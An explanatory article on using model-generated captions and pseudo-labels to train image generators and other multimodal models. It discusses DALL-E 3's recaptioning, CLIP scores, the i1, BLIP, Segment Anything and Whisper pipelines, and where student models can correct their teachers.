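# Model-generated captions and pseudo-labels as training data for multimodal systems

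## What are model-generated captions and pseudo-labels, and why are they used?

A model-generated caption is a description of an image, written by one AI model and used to train another. Systems that connect pictures with language need very large numbers of images with matching text. The web has billions of images, but the text beside them is often poor, so many developers now have a model write new captions. This is a form of pseudo-labelling, the older practice of training on a model's predictions as if they were correct.

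In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues show a photograph of a bathtub from the web with three captions. The first is its original alt text, the text a web page attaches to an image for people who cannot see it. A model wrote the other two, one short and one long.

| Where the text comes from | Text |
|---|---|
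| Alt text | now at victorian plumbing.co.uk |
| Short generated caption | a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor |
| Long generated caption (first sentence) | this luxurious bathroom features a modern freestanding bathtub in a crisp white finish |

The long caption continues for four more sentences and mentions a wooden wall, three hanging lamps, a window and a potted plant. A model trained on the alt text could learn to connect this picture with a plumbing shop, while one trained on the long caption gets words for most of the objects in the room, along with some promotional language (a "serene and relaxing ambiance"). Recaptioning means replacing or supplementing the original text of a whole dataset in this way.

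### The three models involved

A captioner takes in an image and puts out text. Inside, it is a language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment from the ones before it, with the image as an extra input. Given an image $i$ and its text $t_1, \dots, t_n$, training adjusts the captioner's parameters to raise

$$\sum_j \log P(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}, F(i))$$

where $F(i)$ is a compressed numerical summary of the image. The captioner that Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, built has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, two small layers convert those vectors into a form the language model accepts, and Meta's Llama 3, in its 8-billion-parameter version, writes the caption. A captioner learns to write whatever usually stands next to such a picture, so one that has seen only web captions will write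 like them. Betker and colleagues met this problem: their captioner was reluctant to describe details until they trained it further on better examples. Many developers now skip building a captioner and prompt a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model that maps an image or a text to a vector and does not generate text. It is trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. A batch of $N$ image-text pairs has $N \times N$ possible combinations, and training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ real pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. The whole training set held 400 million pairs. The team had first tried to predict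 the exact words of each caption, but found that matching whole texts to images taught the model much faster.

The same vectors give a cheap measure of how well a caption fits an image. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define the CLIP score of an image vector $v$ and a caption vector $c$ as

$$\text{CLIP-S}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v), 0)$$

The factor of 2.5 is used because the observed cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. Other papers scale differently. Betker and colleagues multiply the cosine by 100, so they report a cosine of 0.32 as 32 rather than 0.8.

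Hessel and colleagues found that the CLIP score agreed with 17,000 expert ratings of captions better than earlier measures did, even though those measures used several human-written captions for comparison and the CLIP score used none. They also tested it on pairs of captions in which one had a single wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The correct caption was rated higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the score missed about one error in eight.

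Long captions are harder to score with CLIP, because the original model cuts text off at 76 tokens (words or word fragments) and was trained on web text, much of it short. Li and colleagues compared their long generated captions with the original web text. The generated captions scored 49.57 against 50.43 with a standard CLIP model, but 89.91 against 10.09 with a version tuned for long text, which they read as a nearly ninefold improvement. Each pair of figures sums to 100, though, so they look like relative scores split between the two captions. If so, the tuned model scores the generated text much higher, but the ratio does not measure how much better that text fits the image.

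A text-to-image model does the reverse of a captioner, generating an image from a written prompt. Most current ones are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds noise to an image, and the model learns to remove it with the caption as a guide. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to build such a model from public data, used 250 steps in its experiments. The model learns to link words with visual features from each image-caption pair. If captions of street scenes never mention the stop signs, the model may still learn to draw stop signs in streets, but it has little to learn from about what the words "stop sign" refer to.

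### From pseudo-labels to captions

The term pseudo-label comes from image classification. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained a neural network to classify handwritten digits when only a few of the training images had labels, a problem known as semi-supervised learning. For each unlabelled image, Lee used the digit to which the network gave the highest probability as if it were the true label, and recalculated these labels after every update. The error rate on new images fell from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 labelled digits, and from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100.

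Lee argues that a network can improve by training on its own guesses because this pushes it towards confident predictions. That moves the boundaries between classes into regions with few examples, which is where they should be if images of the same digit cluster together.

In *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2024) trace the method's use in deep learning for vision back to Lee's paper. They also extend the term to cases in which one network, the teacher, supplies the labels and another, the student, learns from them. The student can be larger than the teacher or a later version of it. Under this broader definition, a captioner is a teacher and each of its captions is a pseudo-label.

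Generated captions are harder to filter than digit labels. A digit has one correct label out of ten, and the network assigns a probability to its prediction, which a developer can use to discard doubtful labels. An image has many acceptable descriptions. A long caption also makes a dozen separate claims, of which only ten may be right, and the captioner doesn't output a simple score showing which claims are correct.

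Lee's network labelled its own training data, so it was both teacher and student, which is the simplest form of the teacher-student arrangement. The only outside information it gained came from the unlabelled images.

In another common arrangement, a stronger model labels training data for weaker ones. The ShareGPT4V dataset consists of detailed captions that originate with GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI. Li and colleagues list several later models that benefited from training on it. The weaker models can acquire some of the stronger model's ability without the cost of developing it.

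A model can also label training data for a different kind of model, as when a captioner writes the text used to train an image generator. DALL-E 3 is the best-known example. A recent one is the i1 generator, whose image captions all came from a version of Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL. The teacher and student do different jobs, so it makes little sense to ask which is stronger.

Finally, models can repeatedly label data for each other. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) describes one round of such a loop. A vision-language model captions an image, and an image generator generates new images from the caption. The method treats objects that appear in both the original and the new images as evidence of what is really there, and trains the vision-language model to prefer descriptions that fit this evidence. Retraining both models on each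 other's output over many rounds risks model collapse, a loss of quality or variety.

Ordinary pipelines already contain parts of this loop. Three of the datasets used to train i1 contain images from other generators, including Midjourney and FLUX, and Qwen3-VL captioned those images. In the reverse direction, *Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026) trains a captioner on generated images, but first has to correct the accompanying texts where they do not match the images.

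### Omission and hallucination

A caption can fail by leaving out something visible (omission) or by describing something that is not in the image (hallucination). In one example from Li and colleagues, their captioner replaced a photograph's web caption, "Western Kingbird", with two sentences about a small gray and yellow bird on a brown branch. The new caption describes the picture much more fully but loses the species name.

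Betker and colleagues report that the captioner behind DALL-E 3 often made up a genus and species for plants in botanical drawings, even when the correct name was printed in the drawing. With birds, it either invented the species or left it out. Larger models seem to be better at identifying specific subjects, though the evidence here is a single picture. In *Let ViT Speak* (2026), the two smaller of three captioners mistook one Pokémon character, Bulbasaur, for another, Charmander, and the largest got it right.

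Asking a captioner for more detail reduces omissions but gives it more chances to be wrong. *DenseAnnotate* (2025) shows one image with two existing captions. The caption from COCO, a dataset of short human-written captions, lacks detail, while the one from ShareGPT4V is detailed but has several inaccuracies. The wording of the prompt also matters. *Lens* (2026) captioned the 800 million training images for its generator using a prompt to name well-known landmarks, celebrities, characters and dishes instead of describing them in general terms. This should make some captions more specific, but it presumably also produces some confident wrong names.

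The pattern of a captioner's errors can matter more than their number to the student model trained on its captions. Suppose a captioner names the wrong species in 20% of bird photographs. If the wrong names are spread evenly over fifty other species, the right name still appears with 80% of the photographs of any given bird, and each wrong name appears with only 0.4%. A student that learns the most frequent name will be correct, and therefore more accurate than the captioner. But if the errors are systematic, and the captioner calls every kingbird a goldfinch, the student has no correctly labeled kingbirds to learn from, and adding more photographs captioned the same way will not help.

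Recaptioning tends to produce systematic errors because one model with one prompt may write the text for an entire dataset, whereas the original alt text had millions of authors. *Mage-VL* (2026), which describes recaptioning 350 million images for a vision-language model, reports that caption quality depends strongly on the captioner's prompt. Its developers therefore tuned the prompt on 1,000 sample images before the full run.

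Captions can be individually accurate but share patterns, such as all beginning with "a" or all ending with a full stop. Betker and colleagues warn that a generator trained on such captions picks up these patterns as biases. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) gives a possible example from video. Training on generated captions made a model better at retrieving videos than training on users' own captions did, but worse at classifying them. The developers suspected repetitive phrasing, though only as a hypothesis. They found it in about 3% of the captions, which is a small share to explain a drop in accuracy.

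### Why developers accept the errors

The alternative, the text that accompanies images on the web, is often worse. WebAIM (2025), a web accessibility organisation, checked the home pages of the million most popular sites and found that 18.5% of images had no alt text. Of the images that had some, 13.4% had questionable or repetitive text, such as a file name or the word "image". Nearly a third of all images therefore had missing or poor alt text. The figure for 2026 is still more than one in four, according to *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026). These figures cover home pages. Training sets usually leave out images without text, but they have the same trouble. Radford and colleagues found that many photographs in a public collection of 100 million had titles like "20160716_113957.JPG", and only 15 million were left once they kept those with a title or description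 in natural English.

Filtering removes the worst of this but does not add detail. The dataset that Li and colleagues recaptioned had already been filtered from 12.8 billion pairs to about 1.3 billion, but its captions still averaged a length of about 10, compared with 49 for the generated ones. Quality improved less than length did, with GPT-4V rating the old captions 3.71 out of 5 and the new ones 4.14. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) found that web text was noisier than generated captions but more diverse.

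According to *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025), models' detailed captions are still notably inferior to human ones. But people are slow. Annotators for *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) had to talk about each image for at least 60 seconds, and later 90. In *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* (2019), describing an image aloud and transcribing the description took 144.7 seconds on average. At that rate, captioning 100 million images would take about four million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 2,000 people.

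Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *GPIC*, captioned a collection of that size with a small version of Qwen3-VL in about 1,500 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, or roughly a twentieth of a second per image. Most of their captions are short or medium, which somewhat favours the model in the comparison, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. Such speed has helped make relabelling by vision-language models a routine part of training image generators, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, count it among the main sources of recent progress.

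Developers also choose captioners based on cost. Li and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4V would have made captioning their billion images more than 10,000 times as expensive. Chandrasegaran and colleagues ruled out closed models as too expensive and chose an open model with 4 billion parameters over one with 30 billion. The smaller model was faster and scored 1.68 out of 2 for overall caption quality, compared with 1.73 for the larger one. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, although caption scores don't measure how much worse a model trained on the smaller model's captions might perform. When Zeng and colleagues trained the same image generator on captions from five different models, its performance varied substantially depending on the captioner.

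## How does a recaptioning pipeline such as DALL-E 3's work?

OpenAI described the DALL-E 3 pipeline in 2023, and pipelines in 2026 still use most of its parts. A captioner rewrites the captions in the training set, an image generator trains on the new captions mixed with a small share of the old ones, and a language model expands users' prompts before they reach the generator. Betker and colleagues built the pipeline because image generators of the time often ignored words in a prompt or confused their meaning, and the team suspected that the training captions were the cause. Web captions usually name the main subject but omit details such as the sink in a kitchen, the number, positions and colours of objects, and any writing in the picture.

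### Building the captioner

Betker and colleagues at OpenAI trained their captioner with the usual objective of maximizing the summed log-probability of a caption's tokens. Each token's probability is conditioned on the earlier tokens and a summary of the image, $F(i)$, for which they used the image's CLIP vector.

If each word in the caption "a white modern bathtub" is one token, the model predicts the fourth word from "a white modern" and the image vector. If it gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.5, that word adds about −0.7 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01, it adds about −4.6. Training adjusts the model to bring the total closer to zero. "Kitchen" or "sofa" could follow the first three words just as well as "bathtub", so the model can do well only by using the image.

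The captioner receives each image as a CLIP vector because a language model would need too much compute to process the raw pixels. Even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, which CLIP compresses. The team trained the captioner to predict captions and, at the same time, to match images with texts, as CLIP does.

At this stage the captioner still wrote captions like those on the web, with few details, so the team trained two copies of it further (fine-tuned them), each on a small, chosen dataset. One copy learned to write short captions from examples that described only the main subject. The other learned to write what the paper calls descriptive captions, from long examples that also covered the surroundings, background, visible text, style and colouring. OpenAI then ran both captioners on every image in its training set, so each image had its original text,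 a short caption and a descriptive caption to choose from.

### Why some of the original text stayed

The pipeline mixes in some original captions because a generator picks up habits of style from the captions it trains on. Even a trivial habit can do harm. Betker and colleagues give the example of a generator trained only on captions that begin with a space, which will not work properly on prompts without one. A captioner's habits can be hard to detect, and users will not share them. People wrote the original captions, so including some makes the training text more like human writing, and nobody has to identify the captioner's habits first.

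Each time an image comes up during training, the program randomly picks either its original text or a generated caption. The fixed probability of picking a generated caption is called the blending ratio. OpenAI chose 95% for DALL-E 3, so a batch of 2,048 examples would contain about 102 with their original text.

The 5% of human-written captions therefore guards against a problem of style. It probably also keeps some proper names in the training text, though the team does not give that as a reason. The team did not measure how much the 5% helps, because they never trained a model on generated captions alone.

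### What the experiments measured

To compare captions, Betker and colleagues trained identical diffusion models on the same images and changed only the text. Each model trained for 500,000 steps at a batch size of 2,048, or about a billion examples. They then generated 50,000 images with each model from captions in an evaluation set and averaged the CLIP scores between the images and captions.

The first comparison used three models: a baseline trained only on original captions, one trained on 95% short generated captions, and one trained on 95% descriptive generated captions. The team tested each model with original captions as prompts and again with descriptive ones. On original captions, all scores were between roughly 26 and 27, and both models trained on generated captions scored slightly higher than the baseline. On descriptive captions, scores ranged from about 31 to 33.5, and both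 models were clearly ahead of the baseline. The paper concludes that generated captions have "no downside".

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The descriptive prompts came from the same captioner that wrote the training text, so part of the larger gain may come from training on captions in the same style. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on short captions also beat the baseline on long prompts. The test with original captions is fairer, and it showed a small gain. CLIP scores also do little to detect some errors, such as a missing name for a rarer species or a wrong count.

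For the blending ratio, the team trained four models with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% descriptive captions. Partway through, the 65% model was far behind on every evaluation, and they dropped it. Among the other three, a higher share of generated captions always gave a higher CLIP score, even with original captions as prompts. The differences were small, with the plotted scores running only from about 29.1 to 29.8. (These figures are two or three points above those in the first comparison, for reasons the paper does not give, so the two sets do not belong on one scale.)

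This trend alone would favour using more than 95% synthetic captions. OpenAI kept 5% of the original text because of the argument about style, and the blending experiment neither supports nor contradicts that choice.

DALL-E 3 was a larger version of these test models with several other changes. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, a version of GPT-4 that can read images judged 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct, against 49.0% for DALL-E 2. Betker and colleagues warn in a footnote against crediting the captions with the whole gain, because DALL-E 3 had many other improvements over DALL-E 2 and they lacked the time and computing power to test each separately. One of these improvements was a new decoder, which turns the generator's compressed output into pixels. It markedly improved fine details such as text and faces, and the caption experiments did not use it.

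### Rewriting the user's prompt

A generator trained on long captions adapts to them and does poorly on prompts unlike its training data. Most people type only a few words, so OpenAI had GPT-4 "upsample" each prompt into a description like those the captioner writes.

GPT-4's instructions for rewriting prompts specify "extremely detailed and descriptive" text of 15 to 80 words and include worked examples. One expands "a man holding a sword" into a pale figure with long white hair in the centre of a dark forest, holding up a sword that glows blue. Rewriting can also clarify a confusing prompt, leaving the image generator with less to interpret. For example, GPT-4 turned a DrawBench prompt containing a badly misspelled definition of a boat into a plain description of a small vessel on a lake.

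Rewriting the prompts raised DALL-E 3's score on DrawBench from 70.4% to 81.0%. The gains were smaller for DALL-E 2, which rose from 49.0% to 52.4%, and for Stable Diffusion XL, an open generator, which rose from 46.9% to 51.1%. These results are consistent with long prompts helping most when the generator has trained on long captions, although a stronger generator might also make better use of a detailed prompt for other reasons.

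The scoring favoured rewriting, though. The judge compared each picture with the original short prompt and was instructed to ignore any objects the prompt did not mention, so invented details did not lower the score. Such details can be a serious problem for a person who has a definite picture in mind. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports on an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, with 1,891 participants, in which automatic rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by nearly 58%. People whose prompts were rewritten still did better than those using DALL-E 2.

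According to OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card*, ChatGPT rewrites the user's prompt partly to make it more effective and partly to make it comply with OpenAI's guidelines, for instance by removing the names of public figures. An unexpected picture may therefore result from the rewriter, the guidelines or the image generator.

### An open recipe: i1

OpenAI released neither DALL-E 3's training data nor its captioner. Princeton University's i1 image generator is easier to examine because Zeng and colleagues published the model, code and data pipeline in June 2026, along with results from more than 300 controlled experiments. They used an existing model, Qwen3-VL, instead of building a captioner, and gave it each image with the instruction "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph."

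To keep costs down, the i1 team ran their caption experiments on the 13.7 million images of ImageNet-22K, with a generator of about 0.9 billion parameters. They compared five Qwen captioners with between 2 billion and 30 billion parameters. The largest was among those whose captions gave strong results, and they used it for i1. The captions that produced better generators also tended to be longer, so the comparison does not separate the effects of accuracy and length.

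A further experiment tested the effect of caption length directly. The team made a second set of captions, each a single short sentence, and trained six generators on different mixtures of short and long captions. The team scored the generators on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts such as "a purple wine glass and a black apple". It also tested them with each prompt repeated 12 times, and with each prompt expanded into a paragraph by a small language model.

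| Long captions in training | Original short prompts | Prompts repeated 12 times | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The bottom row shows the mismatch that Betker and colleagues had described. A generator trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on short prompts. Repeating the prompt raised the score to 0.49 without adding any information, so much of the failure was due to length alone. Rewriting the prompt added another 0.24.

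Rewriting seems to do more than match the length of prompts to that of the training captions. In the top row, the generator trained only on short captions also improved with rewritten prompts, from 0.47 to 0.60, even though these looked less like its training text.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers should train on long captions and rewrite every prompt, and they built i1 that way. Their results would support training on a mixture of caption lengths just as well. With 60% long captions, the generator reached the same GenEval score of 0.73 on rewritten prompts and scored more than twice as high on the original ones, which would matter to anyone using the model without the rewriter. GenEval is also a weak guide, since the team cites evidence that its scores agree poorly with human judgement.

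These results are hard to reconcile with the DALL-E 3 experiment, in which training on 95% descriptive captions did not hurt performance on original captions, most of which were presumably short. The 5% of original text probably doesn't explain the difference, because i1's test model still scored only 0.26 with 20% short captions. The measures may explain more of it, because GenEval checks whether the right objects appear with the right counts, colours and positions, while a CLIP score can stay high when one of these is wrong.

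i1 contains almost no original web text. The one exception to the Qwen captions is a set of ready-made captions that came with a dataset of generated images. The finished model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 86.73 on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long and detailed prompts, ahead of some generators several times its size. So a generator can do well on benchmarks without the human-written share that OpenAI kept, at least when a language model rewrites its prompts.

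Many generators train on square images, so a caption of the full picture may mention things outside the square. The i1 team therefore cropped each image before captioning it, and shrank the large ones. In a direct comparison, cropping made little difference to benchmark scores. Captions of the cropped images gave 83.72 on DPG-Bench and 50.8 on PRISM-Bench, which also scores visual appeal, while captions of the full images gave 83.16 and 51.3. The main benefit was faster captioning. Chandrasegaran and colleagues captioned the full images in their 100-million-image collection.

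The team also tried five captions per image instead of one. With plenty of images, the gain was modest, as PRISM-Bench rose from 50.8 to 51.9 and DPG-Bench fell from 83.72 to 83.56. The gain was larger with fewer images. This matters for i1 because it draws equally on 11 datasets of very different sizes, so images in the smaller ones repeat more often. By the end of low-resolution training, each of the 1.2 million images in its Midjourney dataset had appeared about 75 times. With five captions per image, each caption appeared about 15 times. The team settled on five captions per image for eight datasets, two for the largest and one for the remaining two, which made roughly 450 million captions for 163 million images.

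The correct wording was already known for two datasets made to teach text rendering, so the team included it in the captioner's prompt. Otherwise, Qwen would have had to read the text from the images and might have misread it.

The final i1 system uses a longer set of rewriting instructions, with 20 examples and a target length of 75 to 150 words. For short prompts, the instructions call for invented textures, materials and lighting. They also call for clear gaps between objects, so that "object detection mechanisms can isolate them". These gaps should help on benchmarks that use object detectors, but most users would not ask for them. When the team gave the rewritten prompts to two other generators, scores hardly changed or fell slightly, but most prompts in that test were already long, so the rewriter had little to fix.

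### How large developers caption images now

Wu and colleagues describe training on captions at several levels of detail as the dominant pattern in industry, unlike i1, which trains on long captions alone. They give the same reason that led OpenAI to rewrite prompts, which is that detailed captions train a generator better but users write short prompts. Training on several lengths prepares the generator for both short and detailed prompts.

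*LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a system that gives each image four captions: the names of its main objects, a few short phrases, a description of the whole scene, and a detailed "photographic" description. Training uses the most detailed one 65% of the time. Alibaba's image generator Z-Image trains on five types of caption, according to *Z-Image* (2025): long, medium and short captions, tags, and simulated user prompts. Most of the simulated prompts are deliberately incomplete. A short caption sums up the whole picture, while a simulated prompt may mention only a woman in the foreground and not the market behind her. Training on these prompts gives the generator practice in filling in what the user did not specify.

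Developers' training mixtures differ widely. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes MOSS-Image, an open generator from the Chinese company MOSI.AI and its university partners.

| Generator | Original text | Generated captions |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (2023) | 5% | 95% long |
| LongCat-Image (2025) | none | 5% object names, 10% phrases, 20% whole scene, 65% detailed |
| i1 (2026) | almost none | nearly 100% long |
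| MOSS-Image (2026) | 20% | about 27% each of short, medium and long |

The MOSS-Image figures apply when an image has both original text and all three generated captions. MOSS-Image's short captions average 21 tokens and its long ones average 235. The table shows that developers still don't agree on how much human-written text to keep, three years after OpenAI chose 5%.

The captioner's input has changed more. DALL-E 3's captioner received only the image, and it often invented names or left them out. Meituan first uses other models to identify any celebrities, fictional characters, species and brands in an image and to read any text, then passes the results to the captioner. Meituan's detailed captions come from a version of Qwen2.5-VL that the company fine-tuned because the standard model had enough world knowledge but formatted its captions inconsistently.

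Z-Image's captioner transcribes all the text in an image before describing the rest, so it misses fewer words, especially in images dense with text. It keeps the text in its original language, since a translated caption would teach the generator to draw the wrong characters. To help it get names right, the captioner also receives background information about the image, which *Z-Image* reports significantly reduces invented names. To keep improving the captioner, people and AI models check samples of its work, experts correct the rejected captions, and the captioner is trained again on the results.

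Some pipelines also give the web text to the captioner. The captioner for MOSS-Image, Google's Gemma 4, gets each image with its original caption. Given a photograph captioned "Western Kingbird", such a captioner can describe the bird's colours and still keep its name. It could also copy a mistake from the web text, so this only helps where that text is mostly right.

*Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a more selective approach. The developers compute a CLIP score for each image and its web text, and replace the text only if the score is below a threshold, which they set using a human-labelled sample. They also tag every caption with its source, including whether the captioner had seen the web text.

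Captions can also replace some filtering. The MOSS-Image team kept pictures with watermarks, blurred faces or compression damage at this stage and had the captions mention these flaws. The generator should then learn to connect a watermark with the word "watermark" and leave it out when the prompt does not ask for one. For part of the data, the team also made structured captions, which list each object and piece of text with its coordinates.

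Developers now design the rewriter and the training captions to fit each other. OpenAI made prompts resemble the training captions. Alibaba also adapts the generator to the rewriter, by fine-tuning Z-Image on captions that its prompt rewriter has expanded. In MOSS-Image, OpenAI's GPT-6 looks up facts and reference pictures, plans the layout, and writes it out in much the same structured format used to train the generator. Alibaba sorts its newer generator's failures by cause, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). The company adds training data when the generator lacks some knowledge, and adjusts only the rewriter when the generator has the ability but misinterprets the request.

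*Prune to Expand* (2026), however, reports that the captions that most improve a generator are not necessarily the best for training a rewriter. A dense caption includes many details that nobody could infer from a short prompt, and a rewriter trained to produce all of them presumably learns to make things up. The method therefore uses the short prompt to select sentences from the dense caption, and trains the rewriter only on those.

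## How do pseudo-labelling loops work, and when does the student correct its teacher?

Pseudo-labelling methods differ in detail, but most of them follow the same steps:

1. Train a teacher on examples with trusted labels, usually ones that people wrote or checked.
2. Use the teacher to label a larger set of new examples.
3. Score each new label, and discard those that fall below a threshold or fail some other filter.
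4. Train a student on the labels that remain, often together with the trusted ones.
5. Stop, or make the student the next teacher and return to step 2.

If $D$ is the trusted data, $f_k$ the teacher in round $k$, $s$ the score and $\tau$ the threshold, one round is

$$f_{k+1} = \text{Train}\big(D \cup \{(x, f_k(x)) : s(x, f_k(x)) \ge \tau\}\big)$$

The simplest score is the teacher's own confidence. A threshold of 0.9 keeps a digit that the teacher labels a 7 with probability 0.97 and discards one that it labels a 7 with probability 0.55. A high threshold gives cleaner labels but leaves mostly easy examples, which the teacher could already handle.

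Not every pipeline uses every step. Lee's digit classifier had no threshold, and DALL-E 3's developers stopped after one round.

No new trusted labels enter the loop after step 1 unless people add them. If the student outperforms its teacher, the improvement has to come from somewhere else, such as the new examples, the filter, or something the student had already learned.

### BLIP's captioner and filter

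Li, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to web captions in *BLIP*, a year before DALL-E 3. The Salesforce team first trained a vision-language model on 14 million images, most of them with text from the web. They then fine-tuned two copies of this model on COCO's human-written captions, one as a captioner and the other as a filter that predicts whether a text matches an image.

The captioner wrote one new caption for each web image. For a photograph whose web text was "from bridge near my house", it produced "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". The filter then compared both texts with the image and removed any that it classed as a mismatch, so an image could keep its web text, its generated caption, both or neither. The team then trained a new model on the remaining pairs and the human-annotated data.

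This raised the number of texts from 15.3 million to 24.7 million. The team tested how often a model's first choice of caption for a COCO photograph was correct. The share rose from 78.4% with the original data to 80.6%. It was 79.1% with only the captioner and 79.7% with only the filter, so each component contributed. More text also means more training, which could have explained the gain. The team therefore repeated the original web text until it also reached 24.7 million examples, and the model trained on it scored 78.3%, no better than with the original data.

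The captioning method that had more of its output rejected by the filter led to a better model. When the captioner searched for the most probable caption, the filter rejected 19% of its output, and the resulting model scored 79.6%. When the captioner picked each word at random from the likely candidates, the filter rejected 25%, but the model scored 80.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that the most probable captions repeat phrases common in the dataset and so teach the student little.

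BLIP ran the loop once, and the paper leaves further rounds to future work. Its success also depended on COCO. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) describes an attempt at the same loop without clean human captions, using a captioner trained on filtered web text and a standard CLIP model as the filter. Captioning scores rose only marginally above that captioner's own. This fits the view that BLIP's loop mainly applied what the model had learned from COCO to millions of other images, although the substitute filter may also have been weaker than BLIP's.

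### Segment Anything

In image segmentation, the label is a mask that marks which pixels belong to an object. The web has plenty of captions, even if they are poor, but hardly any masks. So in *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) at Meta used SAM, the model they were training, to help build its dataset, and reduced the human share of the work in stages.

| Stage | Images | New masks | Annotator's time per mask |
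|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators draw with the model's help | 120,000 | 4.3 million | 34 seconds, falling to 14 |
| Model marks clear objects, annotators add the rest | 180,000 | 5.9 million | 34 seconds |
| Model works alone | 11 million | 1.1 billion | none |

The first version of SAM learned from public segmentation datasets. Professional annotators then clicked on an object, SAM proposed a mask, and the annotators corrected it with a brush and eraser. The team retrained SAM six times during this stage, using only the newly annotated masks. Annotators worked faster as the proposals improved, and the average number of masks per image rose from 20 to 44.

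The annotators had started with the most prominent objects, so the early masks covered few inconspicuous ones. In the second stage, the team trained a detector on the first-stage masks and used it to fill in the objects it detected with high confidence. Annotators then marked only the missing objects, which were harder, so the time per mask went back up to 34 seconds. The team retrained SAM five more times, and the average reached 72 masks per image.

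In the last stage, the team prompted SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points on each image. For each point, SAM could return masks for a whole object, a part and a smaller part, such as a person, a shirt and a button. The team then filtered the masks in two ways. The first filter used SAM's own estimate of each mask's accuracy. The second tested stability. SAM assigns each pixel a probability of belonging to the object, and a mask passed if its outline hardly moved when the cut-off shifted slightly above or below 0.5. Removing duplicates left about 100 masks per image. At 14 seconds per mask, people would have needed more than four million hours to draw all the masks across the dataset.

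To check the automatic masks, Mintun and colleagues had annotators correct about 50,000 of them, on 500 images. For 94% of the masks, the overlap between the original and corrected versions was more than 90% of the total area they covered. Earlier studies had put the agreement between two human annotators at 85% to 91%. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because the annotators started from its masks and used its tools, while two people drawing separately have no common starting point. It also leaves out objects that SAM missed entirely.

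A better test of the automatic masks is how well a model trained on them performs. A model trained only on automatic masks scored about half a point lower, on a scale of 100, than one trained on all the data with the human-assisted masks repeated ten times. Because the difference was so small, the team trained its standard model on the automatic masks alone. Human annotation influenced that model only through the teacher that generated the masks.

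A more recent loop keeps people in every round. *SurgSLOT* (2025) describes a system that tracks instruments and tissue in videos of operations. Its developers started from SAM 2, a later version of SAM for video, and fine-tuned it on masks rebuilt from existing annotations. In each round the model proposes masks, annotators correct and cross-check them, a senior surgeon reviews the result, and the developers retrain the model. In a test with 200 instrument masks, one annotator drew 3 masks a minute by hand and 26 with the model's help. The test measured only speed. An unreviewed error could be harmful in surgery, which is a good reason not to copy SAM's last stage.

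### Whisper and the transcripts of other machines

Developers of speech recognition systems have both rejected and welcomed machine-written labels. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Many of those transcripts came from older speech recognisers, and the team removed as many of these as it could find to keep Whisper from learning what the paper calls "transcript-ese".

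Older systems often left out features that are hard to hear, such as commas, question marks, paragraphs and capital letters. A transcript entirely in capitals or without a single comma was therefore probably machine-written, and the team wrote rules to catch such cases. After training a first model, the team calculated its error rate on each source of training data and inspected by hand the large sources with the highest error rates. They found machine-written captions that the rules had missed, along with transcripts that were incomplete or out of sync with the audio. A trained student can thus help find bad labels in its own training data.

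Human transcripts also caused errors. Many named the speaker, whom a listener can seldom identify from 30 seconds of audio, so early versions of Whisper guessed at speakers' names and were almost always wrong. Brief fine-tuning on transcripts without speakers' names stopped this.

A year later, Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, trained a smaller model on Whisper's own transcripts. The team, at the AI company Hugging Face, took 21,170 hours of speech from nine public datasets and transcribed it all again with Whisper large-v2. The recordings already had transcripts, and the team used these only as a filter. They calculated the word error rate between the two versions,

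$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{missing} + \text{added words}}{\text{words in the existing transcript}}$$

and dropped a recording if the rate was too high. If Whisper gets one word wrong in a ten-word sentence, the rate is 10%. A made-up sentence would usually push it far higher.

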